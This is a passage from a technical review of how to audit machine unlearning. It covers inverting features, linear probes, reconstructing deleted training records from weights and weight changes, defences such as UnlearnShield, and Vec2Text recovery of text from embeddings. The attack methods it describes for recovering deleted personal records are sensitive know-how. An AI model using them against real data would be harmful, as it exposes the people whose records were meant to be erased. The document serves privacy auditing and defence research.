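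- IR-152 has 152 layers and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and so carry detail forward. The error stayed below 0.02 up to block 48. It jumped at block 49, where the grid of image positions shrinks from 8×8 to 4×4.
- VGG19 has no skip connections. Reconstructions were accurate before block 26, but the error was 0.066 at block 30 and 0.137 at block 39, although both blocks have an 8×8 grid.
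- A six-layer vision transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each small patch of the image, allowed accurate reconstruction even from its last layer.

Lower spatial resolution therefore coincides with the jump in one network but cannot explain it in another. Liu and colleagues attribute the jump to a change in what the layer encodes, from the details of an image to its class. They track this with the mean squared radius of a class c,

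R² = the average of ‖φ(x) − μ‖² over the images x in class c

where μ is the average representation of that class. When R² is small, all bird photographs have nearly the same representation, and little remains to tell one from another. An auditor can compute this at every layer before training any decoder. Because R² depends on the scale of the features, it makes sense to compare it with the distances between class averages.

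Beyond this transition, the decoder's training data increasingly determine the picture. Liu and colleagues inverted a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters using decoders trained on other scripts. All the decoders reconstructed the images accurately from the earlier layers. From the deeper layers, a decoder trained on digits tended to draw shapes like a 0, and one trained on a set that includes Latin letters drew shapes like a D. These outputs look like clean handwriting, so an auditor who judged them by sharpness alone could mistake them for successful reconstructions.

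Better decoders helped more before the transition than after it. Improvements to the decoder and its input raised PSNR from 22.2 to 24.0 at block 40 of IR-152, but only from 17.2 to 17.9 at block 50. So a weak decoder is a bigger problem in the layers that still preserve the image.

The layers that are easiest to invert are not necessarily the best ones for an unlearning audit. A layer that preserves almost any image will probably do so in a retrained model too, so comparing the models at that layer has little power to detect whether unlearning worked. Late layers differ more between models but retain less detail about individual records. A sensible procedure is to compare the original and retrained models first and choose the layers at which their reconstructions differ, before examining the unlearned model.

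Checking only the last layer is not enough. According to *Erase at the Core* (2026), recent work finds that most unlearning methods leave the intermediate layers very similar to those of the original model. If a method scrambles only the final representation, someone can remove the last block and attach a new head to the one before it.

### The FG-OrIU audit

*FG-OrIU* contains one of the few unlearning audits with pixel scores. Its method, also called FG-OrIU, forgets classes over several rounds. It finds the directions that carry most of the forgotten classes' features in the original model, then trains small add-on modules so that the new features avoid those directions. For the comparison, the researchers froze the prediction head under every method so that none could appear to forget by changing only the head.

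They then ran images from forgotten classes through each unlearned model, took the features from the last block, and inverted them with a deep image prior. The table gives SSIM and PSNR for the three experiments. DER and FDR are methods from continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. GS-LoRA is an unlearning method that also trains small add-on modules.

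| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.94 / 31.3 | 0.95 / 31.2 | 0.93 / 31.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.75 / 23.4 | 0.63 / 21.1 | 0.60 / 22.0 |
| DER | 0.60 / 21.2 | 0.49 / 19.2 | 0.53 / 20.0 |
| FDR | 0.34 / 16.9 | 0.66 / 22.2 | 0.49 / 19.8 |
| GS-LoRA | 0.39 / 17.6 | 0.38 / 17.3 | 0.41 / 15.9 |
| FG-OrIU | 0.01 / 8.4 | 0.02 / 8.7 | 0.01 / 8.6 |

The gap between FG-OrIU and the other methods is large and consistent. The other methods change order between experiments, and three experiments are too few to rank them. FDR, for example, has the second-lowest SSIM in the first experiment and the highest of any unlearned model in the second.

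FG-OrIU's PSNR is only 8.4 decibels. A uniform image of the right average brightness scores about 12 decibels against a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, so the reconstruction was probably further from the original than a blank image would be. This could mean that the features no longer describe the photograph, or that the search did not find an image that matched them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which, because they do not include the feature mismatch.

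More importantly, the table has no row for a retrained model. A face recognition model has to encode faces it has never seen, so a model retrained without these people might still allow a fairly good reconstruction. If its reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.6, DER's 0.60 in the first experiment would match the result of successful removal, and FG-OrIU would have destroyed far more information than retraining does. If they had an SSIM of 0.1, all the methods except FG-OrIU would have left some information about these people in the features. The audit shows that FG-OrIU changed the features most, but not which methods failed to remove the classes.

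The paper's accuracy tables include a model called "Retrain", but it would make a poor reference. The researchers started it from random weights and gave it only as many passes through the data as the unlearning methods. On a set of 100 faces, its retain accuracy was between 9% and 11% when they removed 5, 10 or 50 people, compared with over 72% for the original model. It had barely learned to recognise anybody, so we could learn little from it about how well a properly retrained network would preserve an unfamiliar face.

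The researchers also froze each unlearned model's features and trained a new head on the whole dataset, including the forgotten classes. For the existing methods, this recovered 15% to 70% of the original performance on those classes. They report that recovery was infeasible for FG-OrIU.

### Undoing the change with a linear map

A change in the features need not be a loss of information. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, tested whether a single matrix could reverse it. Write φₒ and φᵤ for the last representations in the original and unlearned models. They find the matrix W that minimises

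Σ ‖φₒ(x) − W φᵤ(x)‖²

over a set of calibration images. They then run a forgotten image through the unlearned model, multiply its representation by W, and apply the original prediction head. Fitting W took about 6 seconds. The test requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

In the earlier cat example, the photo's representation was (3, 1), where the first coordinate is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". Suppose that unlearning divides the first coordinate by ten. The cat photo's representation becomes (0.3, 1), and the model answers "dog". Two dog photos whose representations changed from (1, 3) to (0.1, 3) and from (2, 5) to (0.2, 5) are enough to determine W, which multiplies the first coordinate by ten and leaves the second alone. Applying W to the cat photo's new representation restores (3, 1) and the answer "cat", although the calibration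 contained no cats.

This works because the dog photos vary slightly along the cat direction. If their first coordinates had all been zero, the auditor could not have learned from them how to restore that direction and would have needed cat photos. The result can therefore depend on whether the calibration images include the forgotten classes.

In the 2025 version, Jung and colleagues used a validation split that shares no images with the forget set but evidently includes images of the forgotten classes. In a separate test, head recovery, they fitted a new head directly to the labels of the same split, and it recovered accuracy on the forgotten classes for many methods. A head fitted without labelled examples of those classes would not have learned to predict them. An August 2026 revision, *One-Point Contraction*, describes the calibration set as disjoint from the forget set, which excludes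 the forgotten images but not necessarily other images of the same classes.

Jung and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the 2025 experiments, they removed three of the ten classes. They report in the revision that, across 14 unlearning methods, the linear map restored accuracy on the forget set to within 5–15% of the original model's. They conclude that current methods mostly apply an invertible linear distortion.

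In the 2025 version, however, the map also partly recovered the forgotten classes from the retrained model, though less than from most unlearned models. The retrained model never had knowledge of those classes, so this recovery must come from features learned on other classes and from what the calibration images add. Only recovery beyond the retrained model's level counts against an unlearning method.

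The CKA scores in the 2025 version support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10 forget-set images, the retrained model's features had a similarity of 0.54 to the original's, while the 12 existing methods scored between 0.62 and 0.90. Most methods therefore left the features closer to the original than retraining would, though several exceeded the retrained model's score by less than 0.1. Jung and colleagues' method, which pushes all forgotten features towards one point, scored 0.10. After the linear map, its forget accuracy was near 30%, about what a model would get by always guessing one of the three forgotten classes. A later section considers whether such methods erase too much.

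The revision also passes the recovered features to a generic decoder to rebuild images. These images illustrate the result vividly but are weaker evidence than the accuracy. The map's target is the original model's features, and the decoder already encodes what an aeroplane looks like, so both can contribute to an aeroplane appearing in a rebuilt image.

### Linear probes and class centres

Gao and colleagues froze each model's features, trained a new linear head (a probe) on the retained and forgotten classes together, and measured its accuracy on the forgotten ones. This method needs neither the original model nor a decoder. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and the larger ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The table shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent, by the number of classes removed.

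| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 | CIFAR-100, 1 | CIFAR-100, 10 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
| Random relabelling | 92.5 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 89.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
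| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 54.7 |

The results are mixed when compared with the retrained model, though without that comparison every method would appear to fail. When one CIFAR-10 class is removed, random relabelling and SalUn leave a score about 15 points higher than retraining does, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ leave a lower one. When one CIFAR-100 class is removed, the retrained model has the highest score in the table, above even the original model, evidently because learning the other 99 classes produces features that also separate the removed one.

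The probe becomes more informative as more classes are removed. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, the retrained model falls to 30.4%, likely because the remaining classes provide fewer of the features needed to separate those 20. The four unlearning methods stay between 54.7% and 57.8%. This gap is the best evidence in the table that the methods left some information about the removed classes in the model.

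To explain how a model can score zero on a class whose features a probe can separate, Gao and colleagues use neural collapse. Late in training, the representations of each class gather around their average, these averages spread out evenly, and each class's row of weights in the head points in the same direction as that class's average. For class k, they measure the remaining misalignment as

‖ wₖ/‖wₖ‖ − (μₖ − μ)/‖μₖ − μ‖ ‖

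where wₖ is the row of weights, μₖ the class average and μ the mean of all the class averages. After unlearning, the retained classes stay closely aligned, while the forgotten class's weights point elsewhere. Under random relabelling, forget accuracy fell to almost zero within the first few iterations, but the probe's accuracy barely changed during the whole procedure.

Neural collapse also suggests a simpler decoder, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average representation. For one CIFAR-10 class, this scored 47.1% on the retrained model, 80.3% after random relabelling and 93.7% after SalUn. These gaps are much wider than with the linear probe. For one CIFAR-100 class, the simpler decoder also scored higher after random relabelling (87.2%) and SalUn (85.6%) than on the retrained model (70.4%), whereas the linear probe scored lower. A trained probe can learn a boundary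 for a new class from general features, while the nearest average works only if the class already forms a compact cluster. The simpler decoder was not always better, since on one Tiny-ImageNet class it scored slightly higher on the retrained model than after either method.

Probes can also detect failures that relearning tests miss. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a vision transformer with a gradient-ascent method. A linear probe recovered between 92.5% and 98.7% of every class, while two relearning methods recovered from 0% to over 99%, depending on the class. For one class, the relearning methods recovered 0% and 1.7% while the probe recovered 94%, so slow relearning is poor evidence that the features are gone.

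### Restoring features inside the network

Jang and colleagues' restoration test uses the unlearned model's later layers as the decoder. They first train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite one layer's vectors as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For CIFAR-10 birds, they pick the 20 features whose activity best identifies birds. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes, which is good evidence that these features matter for recognizing birds.

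In the restoration step, they change each selected feature to

u + 10 · (o − u)

where o is its value in the original model and u its value in the unlearned one, for the same photo. A multiplier of 1 would restore the original value exactly, but a multiplier of 10 goes far beyond it. If o is 2 and u is 1, the new value is 11. After random relabelling, accuracy on birds went from 0% to 100% at each of the three layers tested.

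An auditor could check how much of this comes from the added bird signal alone by adding the same signal to photos of trucks. If these also came out as "bird", the test would be measuring the effect of the added signal. According to the documentation for Jang and colleagues' code, the restoration leaves photos of other classes untouched.

The retrained reference model's recovery is another reason for caution, because its head never had a positive example of a bird. Features from pretraining could explain why the model can distinguish birds from the other classes, but not why it labels them "bird". Perhaps the amplified features lower the scores of the nine classes it was trained on, leaving "bird" as the highest.

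On a second dataset, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the result depends heavily on the layer. When the forgotten class was "gas pump", restoration at layer 8 brought the retrained model to 43.4%, random relabelling to 4.3% and SCRUB to 0.3%. At layer 10, all three exceeded 95%. An auditor who tested only layer 8 would conclude that the retrained model had kept more information about the forgotten class than the unlearned models had.

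Low scores are also ambiguous. The EU-K method stayed at 0% at every layer on both datasets, and Jang and colleagues take this as effective deletion. But as Jung and colleagues describe it, EU-K retrains only the last few layers from scratch and keeps the earlier ones, so the new layers may just be unable to use the injected features. A probe or an inversion at the earlier layers would show whether the bird features are still there.

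### What pixels add to a probe

A probe is usually the better first test of whether a whole class has been removed. It takes little compute, its score is easy to compare with the score for a retrained model, and the nearest-average version can add little that isn't already in the features. Pixel reconstruction becomes useful when the claim is about a particular image.

Suppose someone asks a company to delete one photograph of them from a face recognition model, while other photographs of them stay in the training data. A model retrained without that photograph will still recognise them, so a probe for identity should succeed whether or not the deletion worked. A reconstruction can include details that no other training photograph shares, such as a scar, an unusual scarf or the room in the background. If the unlearned model preserves those details better than retrained models do, this is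 evidence that the photograph still influences it. Unlike a probe, a reconstruction doesn't require the auditor to guess in advance which detail to look for.

The two tests can also disagree when both are correct. In a late layer where all birds have nearly the same representation, a probe can detect that an image shows a bird, but no decoder can reconstruct which bird it was. In an early layer, a linear probe may fail to classify the animal even though a decoder can rebuild the whole photograph, because the information is present but not yet linearly separable.

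Whole-image scores such as PSNR average over all pixels, so a large background that every model preserves can obscure a difference in a small face. It therefore helps to score the disputed region separately, and to fix that region before anyone sees the reconstructions.

There is still little evidence on individual images. FG-OrIU's pixel scores come from forgotten classes, Gao and colleagues tested only class removal, and Jang and colleagues leave individual records to future work.

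## Rebuilding deleted records from weights and weight changes

Most of the tests in the previous section run the disputed photograph through the model, so part of any reconstruction may come from the auditor's own input. An auditor can avoid this by starting from the weights, inverting either the unlearned model alone or the difference between the original and unlearned models. A record rebuilt from the unlearned model alone is evidence that the model still holds it, but one rebuilt from the difference is not, because inverting the difference can succeed even after perfect removal.

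### Why class inversion returns a prototype

To invert a class in their digit classifier, Graves and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the pixels to raise that class's score. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) calls this activation maximisation. The method rarely returns a training record, and the reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier.

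In a linear classifier, the score for "cat" is w·x, where x is the image and w is a list of weights, one per pixel. Among images with the same sum of squared pixels, the one with the highest score points in the same direction as w. If training started from zero, gradient descent built w by adding multiples of cat photos and subtracting multiples of photos of other classes, so searching for the highest-scoring image returns a blend of the training set. A deep network is not linear, but the search still maximizes only the class score. Countless images score highly, and the search does not favour those from the training data. The result resembles a record only when the class is narrow, as in a face recognition model where each class is one person.

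In deeper networks, inversion may not produce even a recognisable blend. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, inverted LeNet, a small early image network, and ResNet-18, and got images that looked almost like random noise. An auditor judging by eye would have recognised nothing for any class, forgotten or retained. But the models gave the images for retained classes high confidence, and those for the forgotten class much lower confidence.

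Zheng and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only the unlearned model. For each class, the attacker starts from several noise images, adjusts each one with gradients to raise the model's probability for that class, and keeps the best. A class whose best image still gets a probability well below the average was probably forgotten. They tested the attack on four ten-class datasets and five unlearning methods, including retraining. It correctly classified 98.5% of classes as forgotten or retained when one class had been forgotten, and 91.2% when three had. For attackers who can only query the model, they replaced the gradients with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines images and keeps those that score best. This version classified 77.8% and 75.9% of classes correctly in the same two cases.

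Zheng and colleagues compare these rates with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is too low a baseline. Always answering "not forgotten" is right for about 90% of classes when one of ten is forgotten, and about 70% when three are. The attack with access to the weights clearly beats this constant answer. The query-only attack does worse than the constant answer when one class is forgotten and only slightly better when three are.

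The attack was as accurate on retrained models as on the others, at 99.75% for one class. Low confidence therefore shows that the developer removed a class, which can matter if the class is a person or a customer, but it does not show that the removal failed. It is also poor evidence that the removal was thorough, because changing the model's head while leaving its features intact can also lower confidence.

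### Recovering single records from trained weights

Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to recover individual training images from the weights of a finished classifier. They rely on a theorem about where training ends up. Let Φ(θ; x) be the score of a network with weights θ, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let yᵢ be +1 or −1 for training example xᵢ. If training continues after the network classifies every example correctly, the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

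minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

At such a point,

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) = 1

where ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The weights are a weighted sum of contributions from single training examples, and the only examples that contribute are those on the margin, closest to the decision boundary. The attacker knows θ and searches for images xᵢ and multipliers λᵢ whose sum reproduces it.

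The gradient of a linear score w·x is x, so we can do the sum by hand. Suppose records A = (1, 0) and C = (3, 1) are in the positive class and B = (0, 1) is in the negative class. The solution is w = (1, −1), which gives A a score of 1, B a score of −1 and C a score of 2. A and B are on the margin, and w = A − B, with no contribution from C.

If C's owner asks for deletion, retraining without C gives exactly the same weights, so no test of the weights could show whether the provider complied, and complying makes no difference to this model. If A's owner asks instead, the retrained weights are (⅔, −1), and C's score falls to exactly 1. This puts C on the margin, so deleting A has made C's record part of the sum.

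In the example, the records (2, 1) and (1, 2) would produce the same weights as A and B, so an attacker who knows only w = (1, −1) cannot tell which pair was in the training data. If a network has far more weights than there are unknown pixels, the search has many more equations to satisfy, which helps but does not guarantee a unique answer. *ImpMIA*, a 2025 paper that adapts the theory to membership inference, reports that Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect images. It also reports that attacks of this family have worked only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples and with simple models, mostly fully connected ones.

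The theorem also assumes a network with no skip connections and no bias terms beyond the first layer, which excludes ResNet-18. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), which extended the attack to more than two classes, notes that this assumption is not necessarily a limit in practice. The restriction to margin examples is harder to avoid, because the sum includes only those examples.

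### Using weight reconstruction to verify a deletion

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, built a verification scheme called UnlearnGuard on this attack. A trusted third party recovers a large set of images from the original model and another from the unlearned model. It then checks each set for an image similar enough, by SSIM, to the record the owner wanted deleted. If only the original model's set contains a match, the third party concludes that the provider carried out the request. It uses the record only for this final comparison, so the record cannot influence the reconstruction.

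The scheme also adds a second search stage, which favours images that the model scores strongly and that stay close to the first result. This improved the match for many training images.

When Xu and colleagues retrained models without certain images, the SSIM for those images fell sharply, while it stayed high for retained images. Membership inference and accuracy barely changed for the deleted images, so neither could confirm a deletion known to have taken place. The reconstructions also survived further fine-tuning and random pruning of 20% of each layer's weights.

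They then tried random relabelling on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recovered more close matches to training images after unlearning than before it. The equation for θ suggests that this happens because a relabelled image is still a training example, so it can still contribute to the sum. It may even contribute more, because an image whose new label contradicts its appearance is hard to fit and probably ends up near the decision boundary. This supports the suspicion that random relabelling defeated Graves and colleagues' class inversion by changing the class scores, not by removing the images.

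The scheme cannot show whether a record was deleted if it could not recover that record from the original model, and owners cannot know in advance whether theirs is recoverable. The matching threshold is also low. Xu and colleagues count about 255 MNIST images as recoverable at an SSIM above 0.15, but they say a reconstruction at that level only partially retains the original. Two different handwritten 3s may well be that similar, and a chance match is more likely because the auditor picks the best from at least twice as many candidates as there were training images. An auditor should set the threshold above the best match that a model retrained without the record produces.

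### From a weight change back to the input

Recovering a record from finished weights is hard because the weights combine the effects of the whole training set. A weight change made to remove one record is a much easier target. Consider a linear layer with one output,

z = w·x + b

and let δ be the error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient is δx for the weights and δ for the bias. A gradient ascent step of size η on this record therefore changes the layer by

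Δw = ηδx and Δb = ηδ

With a step of 0.1, an error signal of 0.5 and the input (2, −1), the weight change is (0.1, −0.05) and the bias change is 0.05. Someone who sees only these changes can divide one by the other:

(0.1, −0.05) / 0.05 = (2, −1)

This returns the input exactly and doesn't require the step size, the error signal or the label. Gradient descent would flip both signs, leaving the ratio unchanged.

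When one step deletes several records, the ratio mixes them together. Suppose the same step also covers a second record, (0, 3), with an error signal of 0.5. The weight change becomes (0.1, 0.1) and the bias change 0.1, so the ratio is (1, 1), which is the average of the two records and matches neither. A layer with many outputs gives one such average per output, each mixing the records in different proportions, so an attacker may be able to separate some of them, though this gets harder as the step covers more records.

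Convolutional layers reuse the same few weights at every position in the image, so a simple division does not work there. The attacker instead searches for an image x′ whose gradient matches the observed change Δ, by minimising

−cos(∇ℓ(x′, y), Δ) + a · TV(x′)

Here ∇ℓ(x′, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for image x′ with label y, and Δ is signed so that it estimates the deleted record's gradient. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. TV, the total variation, is a smoothness penalty like the one in Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search. Matching only the direction is useful because the attacker does not know the step size, and because a record the model already fits has a very small gradient.

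### Unlearning inversion on image networks

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this search to unlearning in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*. Their attacker is the company that hosts a developer's model. It receives the original weights and later the unlearned ones, but no training data or details of the unlearning method. They used a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 for STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. They pretrained each network on 80% of the training data, then fine-tuned it on private data from the other 20%. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned for a single pass.

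The search produced pictures in which the main object was recognisable when the developer deleted one image with a single gradient step, but mostly did not when the developer retrained without the image. Retraining involves fresh randomness, such as the order of the examples, which changes the weights in ways unrelated to the deleted image.

That protection weakened when the private dataset was tiny. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with 4, 8 and 16 images. With 8, some of the images removed by retraining became recognisable, including a deer. The average PSNR was 13.2 after retraining and 12.8 after the single gradient step. Both are close to what a blank image of the right brightness can score, so one could not have detected the leak from average PSNR alone.

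They give no success rate for image recovery and little evidence that it works after large deletions. After deleting 128 CIFAR-10 images at once, they show five readable reconstructions that they selected themselves, one of which has a recognisable cat's eye. In most experiments they also assume that the attacker knows the label, although a test without that assumption gave similar pictures.

A user who can only query the two models learns less, but can still find out which class lost images. In Hu and colleagues' second attack, the user turns noise into ten images per class that the original model classifies with near certainty, then feeds them to the unlearned model and looks for the class whose confidence has dropped most. The original model was fine-tuned on 512 STL-10 images, about 50 per class. The table shows how many of the ten classes the attack correctly identified when they had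 lost images. Random guessing would identify one on average.

| Share of the class deleted | After a gradient step | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

Retraining again leaks less, but removing half a class is enough to reveal it most of the time.

### When exact retraining leaks more

Exact unlearning can be unsafe for simple models, even though these experiments seem to favor it. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) attack linear models that the developer has fully retrained, and in linear regression they recover the deleted record almost perfectly.

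Let β⁺ be the weights trained on all records and β⁻ the weights retrained without the record (x, y). Write X for the table of all inputs, with one record per row, and C = XᵀX, plus a regularisation term if the model uses one. Linear regression has an exact solution, so both sets of weights satisfy known equations:

Cβ⁺ = Xᵀy_all

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = Xᵀy_all − xy

Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

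C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − x·β⁻) x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. So the weight change, multiplied by C, points exactly in the direction of the deleted input. If every input ends in a constant 1 for the bias, dividing the result by its last entry restores the scale.

Suppose two people remain in the data, one with a feature of 0 and a target of 0, the other with 2 and 2. The deleted person has a feature of 4 and a target of 16. The retrained line has slope 1 and intercept 0, and the original line has slope 4 and intercept −2. The change in weights is (3, −2). Dividing these two numbers, as in the single-step example, gives −1.5, which is wrong, because retraining has also refitted the line to the other two people. Multiplying by C corrects for that:

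C = [20 6; 6 3], so C × (3, −2) = (48, 12)

and 48/12 = 4, the deleted person's feature. The factor 12 is the retrained model's error, and since that model predicts 4 for this person, the target must have been 4 + 12 = 16.

An attacker does not normally know C, but can estimate it from other people's data drawn from the same population. Bertran and colleagues did this with 2018 income records from the American Community Survey for three US states. They deleted records one at a time, retrained the model each time and compared each reconstruction with the original record by cosine similarity. The reconstructions were nearly perfect for income regression, though they report curves rather than a single success rate. A strong membership inference attack that used only the original model did little better than chance on a model of the same kind, so deleting a record exposed far more about it than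 the original model had.

For other loss functions, Bertran and colleagues replace C with the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which makes the result approximate. The attack also works when a fixed network computes features and the developer trains only a linear layer on top. The attacker first recovers the deleted record's features and then searches for an input that produces them. This gave recognisable CIFAR-10 images, although the attacked models were only about 40% to 50% accurate. On income data, against a support vector machine classifier with added random features, the attack did about as well as choosing the public record whose prediction had changed most.

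The two papers' results are consistent once we account for randomness in training. Regularised linear regression has only one solution, so the models before and after deletion differ only because of the deleted record. A deep network retrained with a new random order of examples ends up with different weights even if no record is deleted, and these unrelated changes hide the record's effect. Hu and colleagues also found that recovery became harder as they increased the fine-tuning from one pass to three.

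### What a successful difference attack means

In the regression example, the provider computed the retrained line from only the two remaining people. The line would be the same if the deleted person had never existed, so it contains no information about them. An attacker with both models can still recover the deleted person's feature and target, because subtracting the retrained model from the original isolates that person's influence.

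An auditor therefore should not count a successful difference attack as a failure to unlearn. Nor does a failed attack show that unlearning succeeded. If a dishonest provider ignores the request and returns the original model, the weight difference is zero and the attack recovers nothing. A provider can also make the attack fail by adding enough random noise to the weights.

The attack can still provide some evidence that the provider acted on the request. If the difference yields the right photograph, the provider's update must have depended on that photograph. This does not establish how much of the photograph's influence remains.

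The severity of the leak depends on who can get both models. Zheng and colleagues think this access is often unrealistic, because a provider usually overwrites the old model with the new one. That is reasonable for a model that users can only query, but the hosting company may have kept a copy of the old version. For openly released weights, anyone who downloaded the earlier version still has it. Verification can also create this access, as in UnlearnGuard, which gives both models to a third party. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model's distribution much.

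### UnlearnShield

A provider can also disguise the weight change before releasing the new model. Hu and colleagues tried adding noise, pruning weights and fine-tuning on 100 additional images, and concluded that all three reduced accuracy too much. In their averaged results, however, fine-tuning at a medium learning rate blurred the reconstructions about as much as the strongest noise did, and the model's accuracy rose by 17%.

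Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearnShield*, designed a defence specifically against the cosine search. Because the attack looks only at the direction of the weight change Δ, they look for a small perturbation p that turns it. They minimise

1 + cos(Δ, Δ + p) + ½‖p‖² + ½‖f(x) − f′(x)‖

where f(x) and f′(x) are the unlearned model's outputs on the deleted image before and after the perturbation. The second term protects accuracy by keeping the perturbation small. The last one keeps the model's behaviour on the deleted image as it was.

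They tested this defence on ResNet-18 with gradient ascent, deleting one image at a time and averaging the results over 100 images. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the reconstructions' SSIM from 0.753 to 0.288, while test accuracy went from 86.7% to 86.2%. Pruning 90% of the weight change lowered the SSIM only to 0.561. Random noise lowered it to 0.474 but reduced accuracy to 10%, chance level for ten classes. An attacker who knew about the defence and matched images to the perturbed weight change still reached an SSIM of only 0.307. An attacker who tried to estimate the perturbation and subtract it would be a harder test.

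UnlearnShield protects the deleted image from people who have both models, but by design it barely changes how much the model forgets. Membership inference gave nearly the same result with and without the perturbation. An auditor who used difference inversion to grade unlearning would mistake the drop from 0.753 to 0.288 for a large improvement in forgetting.

### Giving the attacker the true gradient

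Jung and colleagues, whose linear feature map appeared in the previous section, wanted to use the attack by Hu and colleagues to compare 12 existing unlearning methods with their own. But they had removed either three classes or a random tenth of the training data, and when thousands of images are deleted together, the weight difference no longer isolates any one of them. So for each forgotten image, they ran the image and its label through the model under audit, computed the gradient of the loss, and gave that gradient to the attacker. The attacker then searched for an image whose gradient matched.

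The image could be reconstructed from almost every model, including the retrained one. Only the paper's own method consistently prevented this. The paper presents the result as pictures, without scores, and treats it as a sign that most existing methods are vulnerable.

The retrained model's result rules out that reading. The model was never trained on the forgotten images, so it could not have stored them, and the picture must have come from the gradient that the auditor computed from the image itself. In the linear layer, for example, an unlearned model given the input (2, −1) might have an error signal of 0.5, so its gradient is (1, −0.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. A retrained model with different weights might have an error signal of −0.2, with gradients of (−0.4, 0.2) and −0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, −1) in both cases. The model's weights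 affect only the error signal, which cancels in the division, so even a layer with random weights would return the input.

Unlike the attack by Hu and colleagues, this experiment uses no evidence of what the provider did. It has the same flaw as running a patient's letter through a language model and then recovering the letter from the hidden states. A stricter similarity threshold would not help, because the image can be recovered whether or not the model has retained information about it.

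The resistance of Jung and colleagues' own method could reflect a failed search, as could FG-OrIU's low scores. Either way, the resistance is a departure from the retrained reference.

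## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

Search engines and chatbots that look up documents usually store an embedding of each text, a single vector that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A hospital might delete its letters but keep their embeddings, or try to remove names or an attribute such as gender from the vectors before sharing them. The auditor then has to check whether anyone can still recover the removed content from the vectors.

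The hospital claims to have cleaned the stored vector, so anything from the original letter that an auditor recovers from it is evidence against that claim, once the auditor has ruled out content that the decoder supplied. This differs from testing a model's weights, where recovering a letter that the auditor has just fed in doesn't show that the weights retained it.

### Vec2Text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recover a text by searching for one whose embedding matches the stored vector. Their method, Vec2Text, needs the vector, the ability to query the embedding model, and a large set of other texts for training. It works as follows:

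1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from the target vector.
2. The attacker runs this guess through the embedding model.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the text of the guess. It writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main experiments. A beam search can keep several candidate texts in each round and continue with those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

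In one example, the text described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birthday and town, and only "an artist" as the profession. The second had the right year and profession, the third differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

Most of the method's success comes from re-embedding its guesses. Without beam search, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of 32-token texts exactly. A corrector that never received the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4.2%.

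In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the experiments with the released decoders. The table shows the share of texts that each study recovered exactly with 50 rounds and beam search. It also gives the original study's token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the text's tokens that were recovered, ignoring order. GTR-base is an open embedding model and ada-002 is an older commercial one from OpenAI.

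| Embedding model and texts | Average tokens | Exact, original (%) | Exact, reproduction (%) | Token F1, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 99 |
| ada-002, web passages | 32 | 60.9 | 4.8 | 96 |
| ada-002, web passages | 81 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 84 |

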